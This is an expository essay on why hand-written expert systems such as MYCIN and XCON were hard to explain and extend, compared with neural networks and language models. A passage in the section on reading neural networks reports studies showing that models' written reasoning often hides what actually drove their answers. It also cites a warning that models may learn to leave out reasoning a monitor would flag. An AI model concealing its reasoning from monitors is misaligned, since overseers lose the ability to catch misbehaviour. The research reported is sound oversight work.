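William Clancey expected these explanations to help medical students, and built his teaching program GUIDON partly to find out whether they did. They were surprisingly little help. Clancey explains in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* that the program treated WHY as a request for the rule that needed a fact and the goal that the rule served. But a student usually wants to know why anyone should believe the rule, or why a good physician would ask one question before another.

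One of his examples is a rule that begins like this:

> IF the patient is older than 17, AND the patient is an alcoholic, THEN …

The condition about age is there to control the questioning. The engine stops at the first condition that fails, so it never asks whether a child is an alcoholic. A student reading the rule might think instead that alcohol exposes adults to an infection that children do not get. Swapping the two conditions would change neither the rule's logical content nor the minimum of the two certainties, but the program might then ask about the drinking habits of a four-year-old. A reader cannot tell from the rule that one condition is medical evidence and the other is there to prevent a silly question.

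The order of the rules raised the same difficulty. MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, which was the order people had entered them in. RULE535 asks about alcoholism and RULE543 about steroids, so a student who wanted to know why alcoholism came first could learn only that someone had entered that rule earlier.

The rules also left out the medical reasons behind them. Under RULE543, if a patient has bacterial meningitis, the evidence about its cause is only circumstantial, and the patient is taking corticosteroids, then the cause may be *E. coli* (0.4) or one of two other bacteria. The rule includes corticosteroids because they weaken the immune response, which allows bacteria that normally live in the body to cause an infection. MYCIN had no record of this, and its knowledge base did not even explicitly state that *E. coli* is a bacterium. The 0.4 is a certainty factor, which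 a reader could easily mistake for a frequency. The certainty factors in such rules generally combined the strength of the evidence with a judgement about how important it was to consider the diagnosis when choosing treatment.

Another rule forbids the antibiotic tetracycline for children under eight. The drug settles in growing bones and permanently discolours the teeth. A physician who knows this can weigh stained teeth against a dangerous infection, but a reader who has only the rule cannot tell how serious the harm from breaking it would be. When Clancey's group asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, the physicians often could not, or answered slowly and tentatively. Experienced physicians skip steps that are the same in every case, so the rules left those steps out too.

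Clancey's chapter is an edited version of his journal article *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (1983), which reports that people who had not written the rules found them difficult to modify. The alcoholism rule suggests why, since an editor who deletes its age condition as medically irrelevant also removes part of the program's control logic, and nothing in the rule's text indicates this.

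Clancey's remedy was to write down the missing knowledge separately. For the steroids rule he distinguished these kinds:

| Kind of knowledge | What it contributes to the steroids rule |
|---|---|
| Strategy | When working out the possible causes, ask about factors that would widen the list. |
| Structure | Steroids are one of the things that weaken a patient's defences, and *E. coli* is one of the gram-negative rods. |
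| The rule itself | If the patient is taking steroids, consider gram-negative rods. |
| Support | Steroids impair the immune response, so bacteria already in the body can cause an infection. |

NEOMYCIN, which Clancey and Reed Letsinger introduced in 1981, mainly dealt with strategy and structure. They moved the order of questioning out of the medical rules and into separate rules that mention no disease. One of these, in effect, tells the program to explore more specific forms of a diagnosis it is already considering. These rules operated on an explicit classification of diseases. When a user asked WHY the program had posed a question, NEOMYCIN could then give the question's purpose as well as the rule that had called for it.

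Clancey describes a demonstration program that gave medical reasons for the 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis. It restated the rules as steps in a general story of infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels to a site, multiplies and causes symptoms. For the rule that links alcoholism to a bacterium called *Diplococcus*, it explained that alcoholics can inhale secretions from the mouth and throat, which lets organisms into the lungs, and that their weakened defences make them susceptible. The reader still has to supply a good deal, for instance that *Diplococcus* is normally found in the mouth and throat and reaches the brain's lining through the blood.

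Clancey doubted that writing every rule in causal terms from the start would have worked. Physicians cannot observe many of the steps in an infection, and often infer them from the diagnosis. A program that reasoned through every step would also be slow to reach the useful questions. He concluded that one set of rules may not be able to serve as both an efficient method of diagnosis and a model of disease that students can learn from.

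### How much work the labels do

Names like "steroids" and "alcohol" make the rules seem to be about those things. Drew McDermott, an AI researcher, warned that such names can mislead the people who choose them. In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976) he complained of "wishful mnemonics", such as calling the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND, which takes for granted what the programmer is supposed to show. McDermott advised calling the loop something like G0034 and then seeing whether the programmer could still persuade anyone that it implements part of understanding.

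Wentworth (2022), in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, applies the same test to models that people usually regard as readable. His example is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and probabilities describe how strongly each cause acts. The season affects how often it rains and how often someone turns on the sprinkler. Either can make the pavement wet, and a wet pavement is slippery. The calculations use only the arrows and the numbers, not the labels that make the diagram seem self-explanatory. With other labels, the same mathematics could describe how the season affects bedroom temperature and exercise, how these affect sleep, and how sleep affects the next day's work.

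If random strings replaced the labels, the model would give exactly the same results. MYCIN's rule about Enterobacteriaceae would become something like this:

> IF X31 is V7, AND X12 is V2, AND X40 is V9, THEN conclude, with certainty 0.8, that X55 is V3.

The engine could apply this rule just as before, but a newcomer would have to work out what X31 stands for by watching when it takes the value V7, much as researchers look for the inputs that activate a unit in a neural network. Wentworth argues that interpretability consists in connecting the symbols inside a model to things outside it, a connection that philosophers and computer scientists call grounding. On his account, a node labelled "tree" needs the same evidence as an unlabelled neuron before anyone can conclude that it detects trees, but the label tempts people to assume that it does.

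The argument is less damaging to MYCIN than to a program that gets its data from sensors. A physician using MYCIN read a question about the dye test, looked at the laboratory report and typed in the result. If the questions had also consisted of random strings, the consultation could not have begun. The labels helped to ground the symbols, because a trained person used them to work out which fact to supply. Naming a variable "pedestrian" in a driving program gives no such help, because the variable holds whatever the vision software puts there.

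Several commenters on the post thought that explicit models had advantages even without grounding. One was a researcher in program synthesis (the automatic writing of programs), who pointed to decision trees that imitate a more complicated trained model and argued that being able to trace a decision back through the tree was already a victory. Another commenter doubted that a tree large enough to imitate GPT-3 would be much use, because a person could trace any one of its answers but could hardly predict what it would do in a new situation without running it. The researcher replied that the same was true of any large piece of software.

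Alex Khripin, another commenter, imagined a hand-written tree detector that looks for green pixels. It is a poor detector, but anyone who reads it can tell that it will fail in a deciduous forest in autumn. Wentworth replied that he would not call it interpretable, because the interpretation "tree detector" is wrong. They disagree partly about what "interpretable" means. If it means that a person can learn from a system's internals why it acts as it does and predict what it will do, Khripin's detector is highly interpretable, though a user who trusts its label will still be misled.

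Another reply was that knowing a system's structure is useful in itself. If researchers discovered that a trained neural network was running a known algorithm for calculating probabilities on an enormous Bayesian network, they would count this as major progress, even if they could not identify a single node. Engineers who use a Bayesian network from the start already have that knowledge. Wentworth accepted this argument in part.

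Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected that the number of parts matters. If one model solves a problem with five unlabelled parameters and another needs 5,000, the smaller one is easier to understand. If one needs a trillion and the other a quadrillion, the difference hardly matters, because nobody will understand either. He suspects that an explicit model of the whole world would also be too large to understand. Byrnes (2025), in *Inscrutability was always inevitable, right?*, uses the example of tyres. They are usually black, but some are other colours, and black ones stop looking black when they are muddy. He argues that source code spelling out facts like this about everything would be so long and complex that it would be basically inscrutable.

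Wentworth's argument is strong on the link between a symbol and the world, since logic inside a model cannot establish that link. But tracing, known algorithms and small size still help a reader follow what the model computes, whatever its symbols stand for.

### What happened when researchers tested readers

Following a computation is useful only if it helps people do something, such as predict the system's output or notice its mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein, Hofman and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, which reports four experiments with a total of 3,800 participants. The participants estimated the prices of flats in New York City with help from a simple model that added up weighted features, such as floor area and the number of bathrooms. Some saw the weights and others saw only the predictions. The model used either two features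 or eight, but its predictions were the same in every version, so any difference in the participants' answers had to come from how the model was presented.

People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were better at working out what it would predict, but they did not follow its good predictions any more closely. The researchers also included unusual flats, such as one with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced far too high because it gave so much weight to bathrooms. People who could see the weights were less likely than the others to notice this mistake and correct for it. The researchers suspected that the extra information had overloaded them, so in the last experiment they drew participants' attention to the flat's odd combination of rooms. The disadvantage then disappeared, which suggests that the weights had distracted people from looking at the flat.

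Most of these participants were online workers, who had little reason to study a formula carefully. *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested a group that included people with formal methods experience, on a task closer to the verification of real systems. Signal temporal logic (STL) expresses conditions that must hold over time, such as always keeping a certain distance from an opponent or reaching a goal before a deadline. The 62 participants read sets of these conditions for a player in a simple game of capture the flag on a grid, and decided whether obeying them guaranteed that the player would stay safe and complete its task. Each set was presented as formulas, in words closer to ordinary English, or as a decision tree.

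On average, participants judged 45 per cent of the specifications correctly, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. They tended to approve whatever they read, so they did much better on valid specifications than on faulty ones. Wrongly approving a specification is the more dangerous error, since people read specifications largely to catch faults. Participants who knew formal methods did somewhat better than novices, but they were overconfident, and about as sure of their wrong answers as of their right ones.

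In a follow-up study, *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (2024), Hurley, Paleja, Suh and colleagues tested whether teaching would help. One group worked through the problems actively, a second did the same and also received feedback, and a third did neither. Accuracy was 65 per cent, higher than in the earlier study, but the three groups did not differ significantly, so the teaching does not explain the improvement.

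Clancey's suggestion that rules should name their intermediate concepts also has a drawback. Lage, Chen, He and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, gave people sets of rules about the meals and medicines of imaginary aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Participants had to predict an output, check a suggested one, or decide whether a change in the input would alter it. Newly defined concepts made these tasks harder than repeated mentions of the same variable did. This may be compatible with Clancey's view that an explanation satisfies people when it connects to concepts they already have, since medical students are familiar with the idea of a "weakened immune system" but no participant already knew about the aliens' diets.

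None of these experiments gave engineers weeks to study a system and the tools to search, test and simulate it. But they are evidence against the assumption that a formula is understandable because it is explicit. A designer who wants people to catch errors by reading needs to give them faulty examples and see how many they find.

### Reading a neural network

Researchers who study a trained network start with much less. They have every weight and can record the activity of every unit, but most units respond to many unrelated things. Researchers often train a second network to describe this activity as a combination of a few "features" from a list of many thousands or millions. People or another language model then look at the texts that activate each feature and suggest a label. Because these labels are added afterward, they are hypotheses, which researchers can test by turning a feature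 up or down and observing what the model does.

Lindsey, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) used a method of this kind to study Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. When they asked the model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, they found features for Texas active on the way to the answer, Austin. When they replaced these with features for California, the model answered Sacramento. This is good evidence that the model worked out the state first, as a symbolic program would. But the method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and it explains one prompt at a time. MYCIN's tree of goals covered every step of every consultation, because the program could reach a conclusion only by working through those goals.

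Another approach is to train networks that are easier to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram, Coxon and colleagues (2025) forced most of a small language model's weights to be zero, so that each unit had only a few connections. They could then isolate a handful of units for a simple task, such as closing a quotation in computer code with the same kind of mark that opened it, and follow how those units worked. The sparse models were less capable than ordinary models of the same size, and the team had not managed to keep them readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

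Before answering a hard question, many large language models write out their reasoning in ordinary language. This chain of thought is much easier to read than features or weights. It can look like MYCIN's replies to WHY, but it is a less reliable guide to how the system reached its answer. When MYCIN listed RULE037 as support for a conclusion, the engine had applied that rule, and the conclusion would have lacked that support without it. A language model produces each word from all the preceding text, including the original question. The written steps can influence the answer, but the answer can also depend on computations inside the network that never appear in the text.

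Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59. One group of the model's features estimated the total while another worked out its last digit, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the method taught in school, adding the units and carrying the one. That would be a good explanation for a pupil, but it came from the model's training text rather than from the computation it had carried out.

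In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael, Perez and Bowman (2023) gave models multiple-choice questions after examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models became more likely to choose A, even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible arguments for it that did not mention the pattern. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2023) cut models' chains of thought short or put mistakes into them and checked whether the answers changed. The answers changed often on some tasks, but on others the models mostly ignored what they had written.

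Models trained to reason at length have the same weakness. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton, Radhakrishnan and colleagues added hints to questions and examined the cases where a hint changed a model's answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its chain of thought 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. Newer models may do better or worse, and researchers have to test each one, because nothing in how these models work guarantees that the written reasons are the real ones.

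A chain of thought can still be useful evidence. Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that when a model can't do a task without writing down intermediate steps, the text has to contain some of its reasoning, so a person or a second program that reads it may catch a plan to misbehave. They warn that a model trained to write reasoning that looks acceptable may learn to leave out the parts a monitor would flag.

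## Why did hand-written systems fail on cases their authors had not foreseen?

A brittle system fails abruptly, and often absurdly, on cases its authors did not foresee. McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert System Need Common Sense*, applied the word to expert systems, programs like MYCIN that are meant to hold a specialist's knowledge, because they are difficult to extend beyond their original scope and usually do not recognise their own limitations. *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (Lenat and Feigenbaum, 1987) describes such a program as standing on a high plateau of competence with a cliff at its edge. People have limits too, but they are competent over a broader range, and general knowledge makes their failures less abrupt. An engineer with an unfamiliar faulty circuit can look up the components, draw an analogy with leaks in a water pipe, or switch the circuit off and on again.

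### Measles, gravity and cholera

The best-known example of brittleness comes from the same 1987 paper, in which Lenat and Feigenbaum imagined someone describing a rusty, ten-year-old car covered in red patches to a program for diagnosing skin diseases. The program, they wrote, "might decide" that the car had measles. Such a program would not know that only living things get diseases. The example is hypothetical, so it illustrates brittleness but is not evidence that a program made this mistake.

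A real example, though often retold inaccurately, comes from TALE-SPIN, which James Meehan described in his dissertation, *The Metanovel* (1976). The program wrote stories by simulating characters who made plans to solve their problems. In one story, Henry Ant goes to a river bank where his friend Bill Bird is sitting, slips, and falls into the river. The story ends "Gravity drowned." *Off the Beaten Plot*, by Montfort and Kusnick, points out that Meehan had implemented gravity as a character. The program had no way to distinguish this force from someone who can drown. It recorded Henry's fall as gravity moving Henry, which put gravity in the river too. Meehan explained that a character in the water could get out with legs, wings or the help of a friend, and gravity had none of these.

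In another version Henry drowns while Bill Bird does nothing. Wardrip-Fruin, in *Reading Digital Literature*, traces this to the program's failure to infer that characters notice when someone arrives nearby. He also shows that both stories were Meehan's English translations of internal records from an early version of the program. Meehan repaired the program by adding knowledge that no reader would think to mention. In a story from the completed program, an ant called George falls into a river and Wilma, who has claws, lifts him out.

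McCarthy's example is MYCIN, a program that many physicians had tested. If a user entered that a patient had cholera bacteria in his intestines, MYCIN would recommend two weeks of the antibiotic tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but cholera drains the body of fluid, and the patient would most likely die long before the course was finished. MYCIN contained no information about death, fluid loss, or how long anything takes.

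McCarthy thought that a physician would notice the omission and treat the diarrhoea anyway. He wrote that MYCIN did reasonably well without common sense as long as its user had some. The same is true of the measles program, since no dermatologist would give it data about a car as if the car were a patient. How brittle a system is in practice therefore depends partly on who uses it.

### Distinctions the program cannot express

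Suppose the skin program records only a patient's age and the colour and location of any spots. The car and a ten-year-old child with measles could then have the same record. Write d(x) for the program's description of a case x, and g for everything the program does with a description. If d(car) = d(child), then

g(d(car)) = g(d(child)).

This holds for any g. Better rules or a faster inference engine would change g, but d has already discarded the information that separates the car from the child. Only a new attribute, such as whether the patient is alive, can restore it.

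McCarthy listed MYCIN's ontology, the kinds of things its variables could stand for. It included bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but not doctors, hospitals, illness or death. MYCIN asked many questions about the patient being treated, but it had no variable that could stand for different patients, so it could not compare two people's infections and would have been hard to modify to learn from experience.

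In *Common Sense Knowledge*, a later part of the same lecture, McCarthy listed questions that MYCIN could not answer with this vocabulary, such as when a patient was likely to go home or what might go wrong if a physician prescribed penicillin. The physicians who supplied the rules had thought about the effects of each treatment, but they had passed on only their recommendations. MYCIN could apply these in cases like those the physicians had in mind, but it lacked the information to work out new ones.

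### Birds that do not fly

A system can have all the words it needs and still go wrong because its rules have exceptions. The standard example starts with the rule "every bird flies" and the fact that Tweety is a bird, which together imply that Tweety flies. If we then add that penguins are birds, that no penguin flies, and that Tweety is a penguin, the system can prove both that Tweety flies and that he does not. In ordinary logic a contradiction implies every statement, so the system can also prove false statements that have nothing to do with birds.

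An author might rewrite the rule as "every bird that is not a penguin and is not injured flies", but this still leaves out ostriches, chicks, caged birds and birds covered in oil, and nobody can be sure the list of exceptions is complete. The longer rule is also harder to use. Before concluding that a bird in the garden can fly, the program would have to prove that the bird is not a penguin, not injured, and so on, when its only information is that there is a bird in the garden.

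Raymond Reiter's *A Logic for Default Reasoning* (1980) offered a different kind of rule, called a default: if x is a bird, and nothing known rules out that x flies, conclude that x flies. It works like this:

1. The program knows only that Tweety is a bird. Nothing rules out that he flies, so it concludes that he does.
2. Someone adds that Tweety is a penguin. With the rule that no penguin flies, this implies that he cannot fly. The default no longer applies, and the program withdraws its conclusion.
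3. Another bird, Polly, has a broken wing. A rule that birds with broken wings do not fly blocks the default for her in the same way. Nobody has had to edit the default itself.

Ordinary logic does not allow the withdrawal in step 2. It is monotonic: adding premises never removes a conclusion, because a proof from the old premises remains valid. In a non-monotonic logic, new information can cancel old conclusions. In *Concepts of Logical AI*, McCarthy argued that much reasoning can remain monotonic when a person has decided in advance what the program needs to take into account. A machine with human-level ability would have to decide for itself what is relevant, and he thought this would inevitably involve some non-monotonic reasoning.

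Defaults can conflict with each other. If Quakers are normally pacifists and Republicans are normally not, the defaults alone do not settle whether Richard Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican, was a pacifist. Checking that a default's conclusion doesn't contradict anything the program knows can also be very slow, and in a sufficiently expressive logic no algorithm can do it in every case. A default also allows only for exceptions that somebody has written down. If Polly's feet are frozen into a pond, the program will still conclude that she flies unless it has a rule that covers this case.

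Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, showed how quickly a realistic rule accumulates exceptions. In their example, a program concludes that a patient has a condition if the doctor asks about it and the patient says yes. An author who discovers that patients sometimes lie adds an "unless" clause, then has to list the things people lie about, such as illegal drug use or insanity in the family. The list changes with social attitudes. The patient may also have misunderstood the question or misremembered the answer, and the doctor may have misheard the reply. Lenat and colleagues proposed that a program could derive many of these exceptions from general knowledge about communication and memory, which was one reason for building Cyc.

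### What an action leaves unchanged

A planning program has to predict what will be true after each of its actions. It is easy to state that painting a door red makes it red, but that statement does not logically imply that the door is still open afterwards or that the window has not moved. In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (1969), McCarthy and Patrick Hayes tried to prove that one person could telephone another, and had to add the assumption that someone who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number. The problem of stating what actions leave unchanged became known as the frame problem.

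A frame axiom is a statement that a particular action does not affect a particular fact. With 20 actions and 50 changeable facts, there are 20 × 50 = 1,000 pairs of an action and a fact. If each action changes two facts, 40 pairs are real effects, and an author may need a frame axiom for each of the other 960.

Reiter's *The Frame Problem in the Situation Calculus* (1991) organised the same information around facts instead of pairs. For each fact, the author writes one successor-state axiom that gives every way the fact can become true or stop being true. For an open door it is:

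The door is open after action a if and only if

- a is the action of opening the door, or
- the door was open before a, and a is not the action of closing it.

If a is painting the door, the first clause does not apply. The second gives the right answer, since a door that was open stays open and a door that was shut stays shut. The axiom does not mention painting, and would not need to mention a hundred other actions that leave the door where it is. In general, for a fact F, an action a and a situation s,

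F(do(a, s)) ↔ γ⁺(a, s) ∨ (F(s) ∧ ¬γ⁻(a, s)).

Here do(a, s) is the situation after the action, γ⁺ lists the ways an action can make F true, and γ⁻ lists the ways it can make F false. Fifty facts need 50 of these axioms. The author also writes about 20 axioms stating when each action is possible, and declares that actions with different names are different, so that painting and closing cannot be the same action. The total length grows with the 40 real effects rather than with the 1,000 action-fact pairs.

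The saving depends on the words "if and only if", which require the author to have listed every way the fact can change, including side effects. In the basic version, every change must also come from a named action, and actions happen one at a time. If the wind blows the door shut, the program can still prove that the door is open.

A medical example shows how much this assumption matters. Suppose a treatment planner has the axiom that a patient is alive after an action if and only if the patient was alive before it and the action was not a lethal overdose. The planner can then prove that a cholera patient will be alive after two weeks of tetracycline. The proof is valid, but the axiom leaves out the effects of the disease. McCarthy used cholera for this purpose in 1984 because the antibiotic and the loss of fluid act at the same time, and he called representing such concurrent events a major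 unsolved problem. Reiter and others later extended the method to simultaneous actions and natural processes. Those extensions let an author describe the effects of cholera, but the author still has to think of including them.

### From sensors to symbols

All of these rules assume the facts they start from are correct. Stevan Harnad asked how a symbol could be connected to anything in the first place. He compared a purely symbolic system to someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese dictionary, who would go from one string of meaningless marks to another without ever reaching a meaning. He proposed building symbols on top of non-symbolic processes that learn to pick out categories from sensory input. A system that could recognise horses and stripes in this way could then use the expression "horse with stripes" to recognise its first zebra.

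In MYCIN, the physician connected the symbols to the patient. A robot or a self-driving car has to assign symbols without a person's help, so any mistake it makes in assigning them becomes a premise in its reasoning.

In March 2018 a test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019), in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software switched several times between labelling her a vehicle, "other" and a bicycle. Each time the label changed, it discarded its record of her earlier movement, so it did not predict that she would cross the car's path until it was too late. The safety driver was also looking away from the road. The software never labelled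 her a pedestrian, because its designers had not provided a symbol for a person crossing outside a crosswalk.

### SHRDLU's closed world

Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, written at MIT between 1968 and 1970, shows how well a hand-written system could perform when none of these difficulties arose. A user typed English sentences about a simulated table with coloured blocks, pyramids and a box, and the program moved the blocks with a simulated arm. It could carry out an instruction to find a block taller than the one it was holding and put it into the box. If told to grasp "the pyramid" when there were several, it prompted the user to specify which one. It could explain why it had moved a block, and a user could define a "steeple" for it as a stack of two green cubes and a pyramid.

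Winograd had chosen the vocabulary to fit the blocks. Only the simulated arm moved anything, so the program could update the facts that an action changed and safely leave the rest alone. The program's database was the whole world it dealt with, so there was no camera to misread a pyramid as a cube. The language processing was a real achievement, but it gave little indication of how a program would perform in a kitchen.

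Winograd became one of the harshest critics of this approach. In *Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1986), he and Fernando Flores argued that a programmer must first describe a domain as a set of objects, properties and operations, and that the program can never work outside that description. In a 1991 interview with the historian Arthur Norberg, he said that he had worked through SHRDLU's famous published dialogue line by line. He said the program would probably answer a question close to one in the dialogue, but he had never tried to make it usable by strangers. The pressure at the time was to produce demonstrations, and he thought the resulting "Potemkin villages" had harmed AI.

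### Are trained networks any less brittle?

Neural networks also fail on unfamiliar cases, but their failures are distributed differently. A current language model is very unlikely to repeat MYCIN's mistake about cholera, since almost any text on the disease gives fluid replacement as the first treatment. Nobody had to foresee the case and write a rule for it. Language models now cover far more of the sort of general knowledge that Lenat and Feigenbaum found missing than any hand-written system did.

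Language models can also fail on simple questions. In February 2026 the software company Opper tested 53 models on a question that was circulating online, which asked whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. On the first attempt 42 models answered that the person should walk, often adding that it was healthier, although the car has to be at the car wash. Only five answered correctly ten times out of ten. This failure is similar to the measles example, except that the models certainly had the relevant knowledge and would have answered correctly if asked whether a car wash needs a car. They failed to use that knowledge when a familiar kind of question about walking a short distance suggested a familiar answer. About 30 per cent of the people in Opper's comparison survey also got it wrong.

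Irrelevant text can cause similar failures. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy, Trivedi and colleagues (2025) added unrelated sentences to mathematics problems. One of these, a fact about how much cats sleep, more than doubled the chance that a model would get the answer wrong. A hand-written algebra program might have rejected the sentence as unreadable, but the sentence would not have changed how the program solved the equation.

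In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for the same weakness in medicine. They replaced the correct option in 68 multiple-choice questions with "None of the other answers", which then became the correct choice. Accuracy fell for all six models, by about 9 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1 and 38 for Llama 3.3. The two models trained to reason at length lost the least. Stronger models have since replaced all six, so the sizes of these drops are out of date, but the test shows a kind of failure that a high score on the original questions would have hidden.

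Failures of hand-written systems are easier to detect when the case lies outside the program's vocabulary, because the program can check this itself. McCarthy complained that MYCIN simply replied "unrecognized response" to new bacteria, such as the one that causes Legionnaires' disease. That reply is unhelpful but not misleading. The cholera case is more dangerous because MYCIN recognised every word and gave advice that looked normal. No check inside the program would have caught the error, but an engineer could have predicted it without running a consultation, by reading the list of things MYCIN could represent, which did not include death.

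There is no such list for a neural network. A language model accepts any text, and its wrong answers are usually as fluent as its right ones. Testers have to look for failures by trying inputs, and a small change in wording may make a failure appear or disappear. Asking the same question several times catches answers that vary but misses an error the model repeats every time. The cause of a failure is also harder to find than in a symbolic program. Ryan's *Story generation then and now*, which compares early story programs with ChatGPT, notes that TALE-SPIN kept track of the state of its story world throughout. Meehan could therefore look up where gravity was and which inference had put it there.

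Developers can train a model to admit ignorance more often. Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most tests reward guessing because they give no credit for "I don't know". On a test of obscure facts, OpenAI reported that its older model o4-mini declined to answer 1 per cent of the questions and got 75 per cent wrong, while a version of GPT-5 declined 52 per cent and got 26 per cent wrong, with almost the same number of correct answers. The newer model did much better, but it still had to judge how likely it was to be right, and judged badly in a quarter of cases, whereas MYCIN only had to look for the name of the bacterium in a list.

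## Why did hand-written systems become so hard to extend?

Many of the failures in the last section had obvious repairs, such as adding a rule, an exception or a new attribute, as Meehan did for his drowning ants. Brittleness persisted because such additions became hard to keep making. Getting knowledge out of people's heads and into a program was slow, a difficulty that AI researchers called the knowledge acquisition bottleneck, and large systems were harder to change than small ones. Two long-running projects, XCON and Cyc, met both problems. XCON did one narrow job for a computer manufacturer, and Cyc was meant to hold common sense in general.

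### Configuring a VAX

Digital Equipment Corporation let its customers choose the parts of their computers, so most of the systems it sold were one of a kind. A typical VAX computer had about 90 components, chosen from about 420. Before the factory could build one, somebody had to check that the order was complete and work out where each part went. Digital had tried several times to automate this with conventional programs and failed. In December 1978 it turned to John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University (not the Drew McDermott who criticized wishful mnemonics). His paper *The Formative Years* describes the program he wrote, which he called R1 and Digital later called XCON.

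One of its rules comes to this in plain words:

> IF the current task is to put modules into the backplanes of a box, AND the program has chosen a module to place, AND the module is a multiplexer, AND it has no panel space yet, AND the number and type of slots it needs are known, AND a suitable backplane has that many free slots, AND that backplane's position and current load are known, THEN switch to the task of checking panel space for a multiplexer.

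A backplane is a board with slots for modules, and this kind of multiplexer connects terminals to the computer. The rule is based on the fact that a multiplexer needs panel space as well as slots. But much of its text deals with the program's progress rather than the hardware. The first condition names the current task, the next depends on an earlier rule having picked a module, and the conclusion only moves the program to another task.

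### What the experts did not think to mention

The first version had about 250 rules, took three person-months to write, and could configure simple orders. McDermott guessed that it had half the knowledge it needed. He then gave it harder orders and showed the results to Digital's experts. Whenever they found a fault, the discussion produced a rule to correct it and usually several more that it brought to mind. Five months later the system had about 750 rules, with twice as many for special cases as for the basic job.

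The experts left things out unintentionally, because they could state much of what they knew only when a mistake reminded them of it. They swore that they had told McDermott everything about two parts of the job, so he wrote those parts as ordinary LISP routines. They had not told him everything, and he later replaced the routines with about 25 rules.

In late 1979 six experts checked R1's work on 50 recent orders. They found 12 mistakes, ten of them in details finer than people normally worked out, and Digital put the program into regular use. Managers expected it would soon get at least 90 per cent of orders right, but from May to December 1980 factory staff filed problem reports on about 40 per cent of orders. The causes divided fairly evenly into five classes: wrong component data, wrong rules, missing rules, mistakes in the order as entered, and complaints about configurations that were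 in fact correct. The first three classes were faults in R1 itself, and they affected roughly 24 per cent of orders. McDermott explained that R1 had processed only a tiny fraction of the possible orders.

The requirements changed too. R1 added any missing parts to an incomplete order, which was one of the main reasons for building it. In July 1980 a factory manager complained about this, because the factory normally assembled what it could and asked the customer about the rest. About a fifth of orders were incomplete, so McDermott and two colleagues at Digital made R1 configure those orders a second time without the additions, which took another 50 rules.

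Digital had good reason to keep working on the program. Histories of AI commonly credit the mature version with configuring 95 to 98 per cent of orders correctly and saving the company 25 to 40 million dollars a year. The savings figure depends on estimates of what Digital would otherwise have spent, so it is less certain than the count of mistakes in the 1979 trial.

### How a small edit could have distant effects

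At first, rules were easy to add, as in MYCIN. McDermott reported in 1981 that adding unplanned features required almost no change to the existing rules.

It was harder to see how the rules depended on each other. They all read and changed a shared working memory, which described the ordered components and the configuration so far. On each cycle, R1's rule language, OPS, compared every rule with this memory, chose one whose conditions held, and applied it, which changed the memory and therefore which rules could apply next. If two rules fitted and one used all the data the other used and more, OPS chose the more specific one.

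Suppose that a much simpler configurer has these two rules:

> Rule A: IF a module is waiting AND a slot is free, THEN put the module in the slot.
>
> Rule B: IF a multiplexer is waiting AND a slot is free AND a panel has room, THEN reserve space on the panel and put the multiplexer in the slot.

1. A multiplexer is waiting, a slot is free and the panel has room. Both rules fit, but B also uses the record of the panel, so OPS chooses B and the multiplexer gets its panel space.
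2. An engineer who works on cabinets adds a rule that marks certain panels as full, to keep them clear for a new product.
3. The next multiplexer arrives at one of those cabinets. B no longer fits, but A does, so the program puts the multiplexer in a slot without any panel space.

Nobody edited A or B, and the engineer's rule mentions neither slots nor multiplexers. A was safe only as long as B handled multiplexers first, and A's text doesn't show that. A new rule can also directly prevent an old one from running. For example, a rule with B's three conditions plus one about the cabinet will run instead of B wherever both apply.

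When a better version of OPS became available in 1980, McDermott and three colleagues rewrote R1. After four person-months they had a slightly more capable program with about 500 rules instead of 750. They dropped about 100 rules that only tested whether a task was finished, which turned out to be unnecessary. They saved about 150 more by removing redundancy, replacing groups of special rules with general ones, and simplifying the program's strategy. McDermott concluded that adding knowledge piece by piece was unavoidable in this kind of work, but was likely to produce a convoluted rule base that people found hard to read. He expected R1 to need rewriting again, and by December it had grown to 850 rules.

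### 6,200 rules, half of them changed every year

*Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that seven years into the project, XCON had 6,200 rules, about half of which changed every year. That is about twelve rules every working day. The program still performed satisfactorily, according to the paper, but was becoming harder and harder to change.

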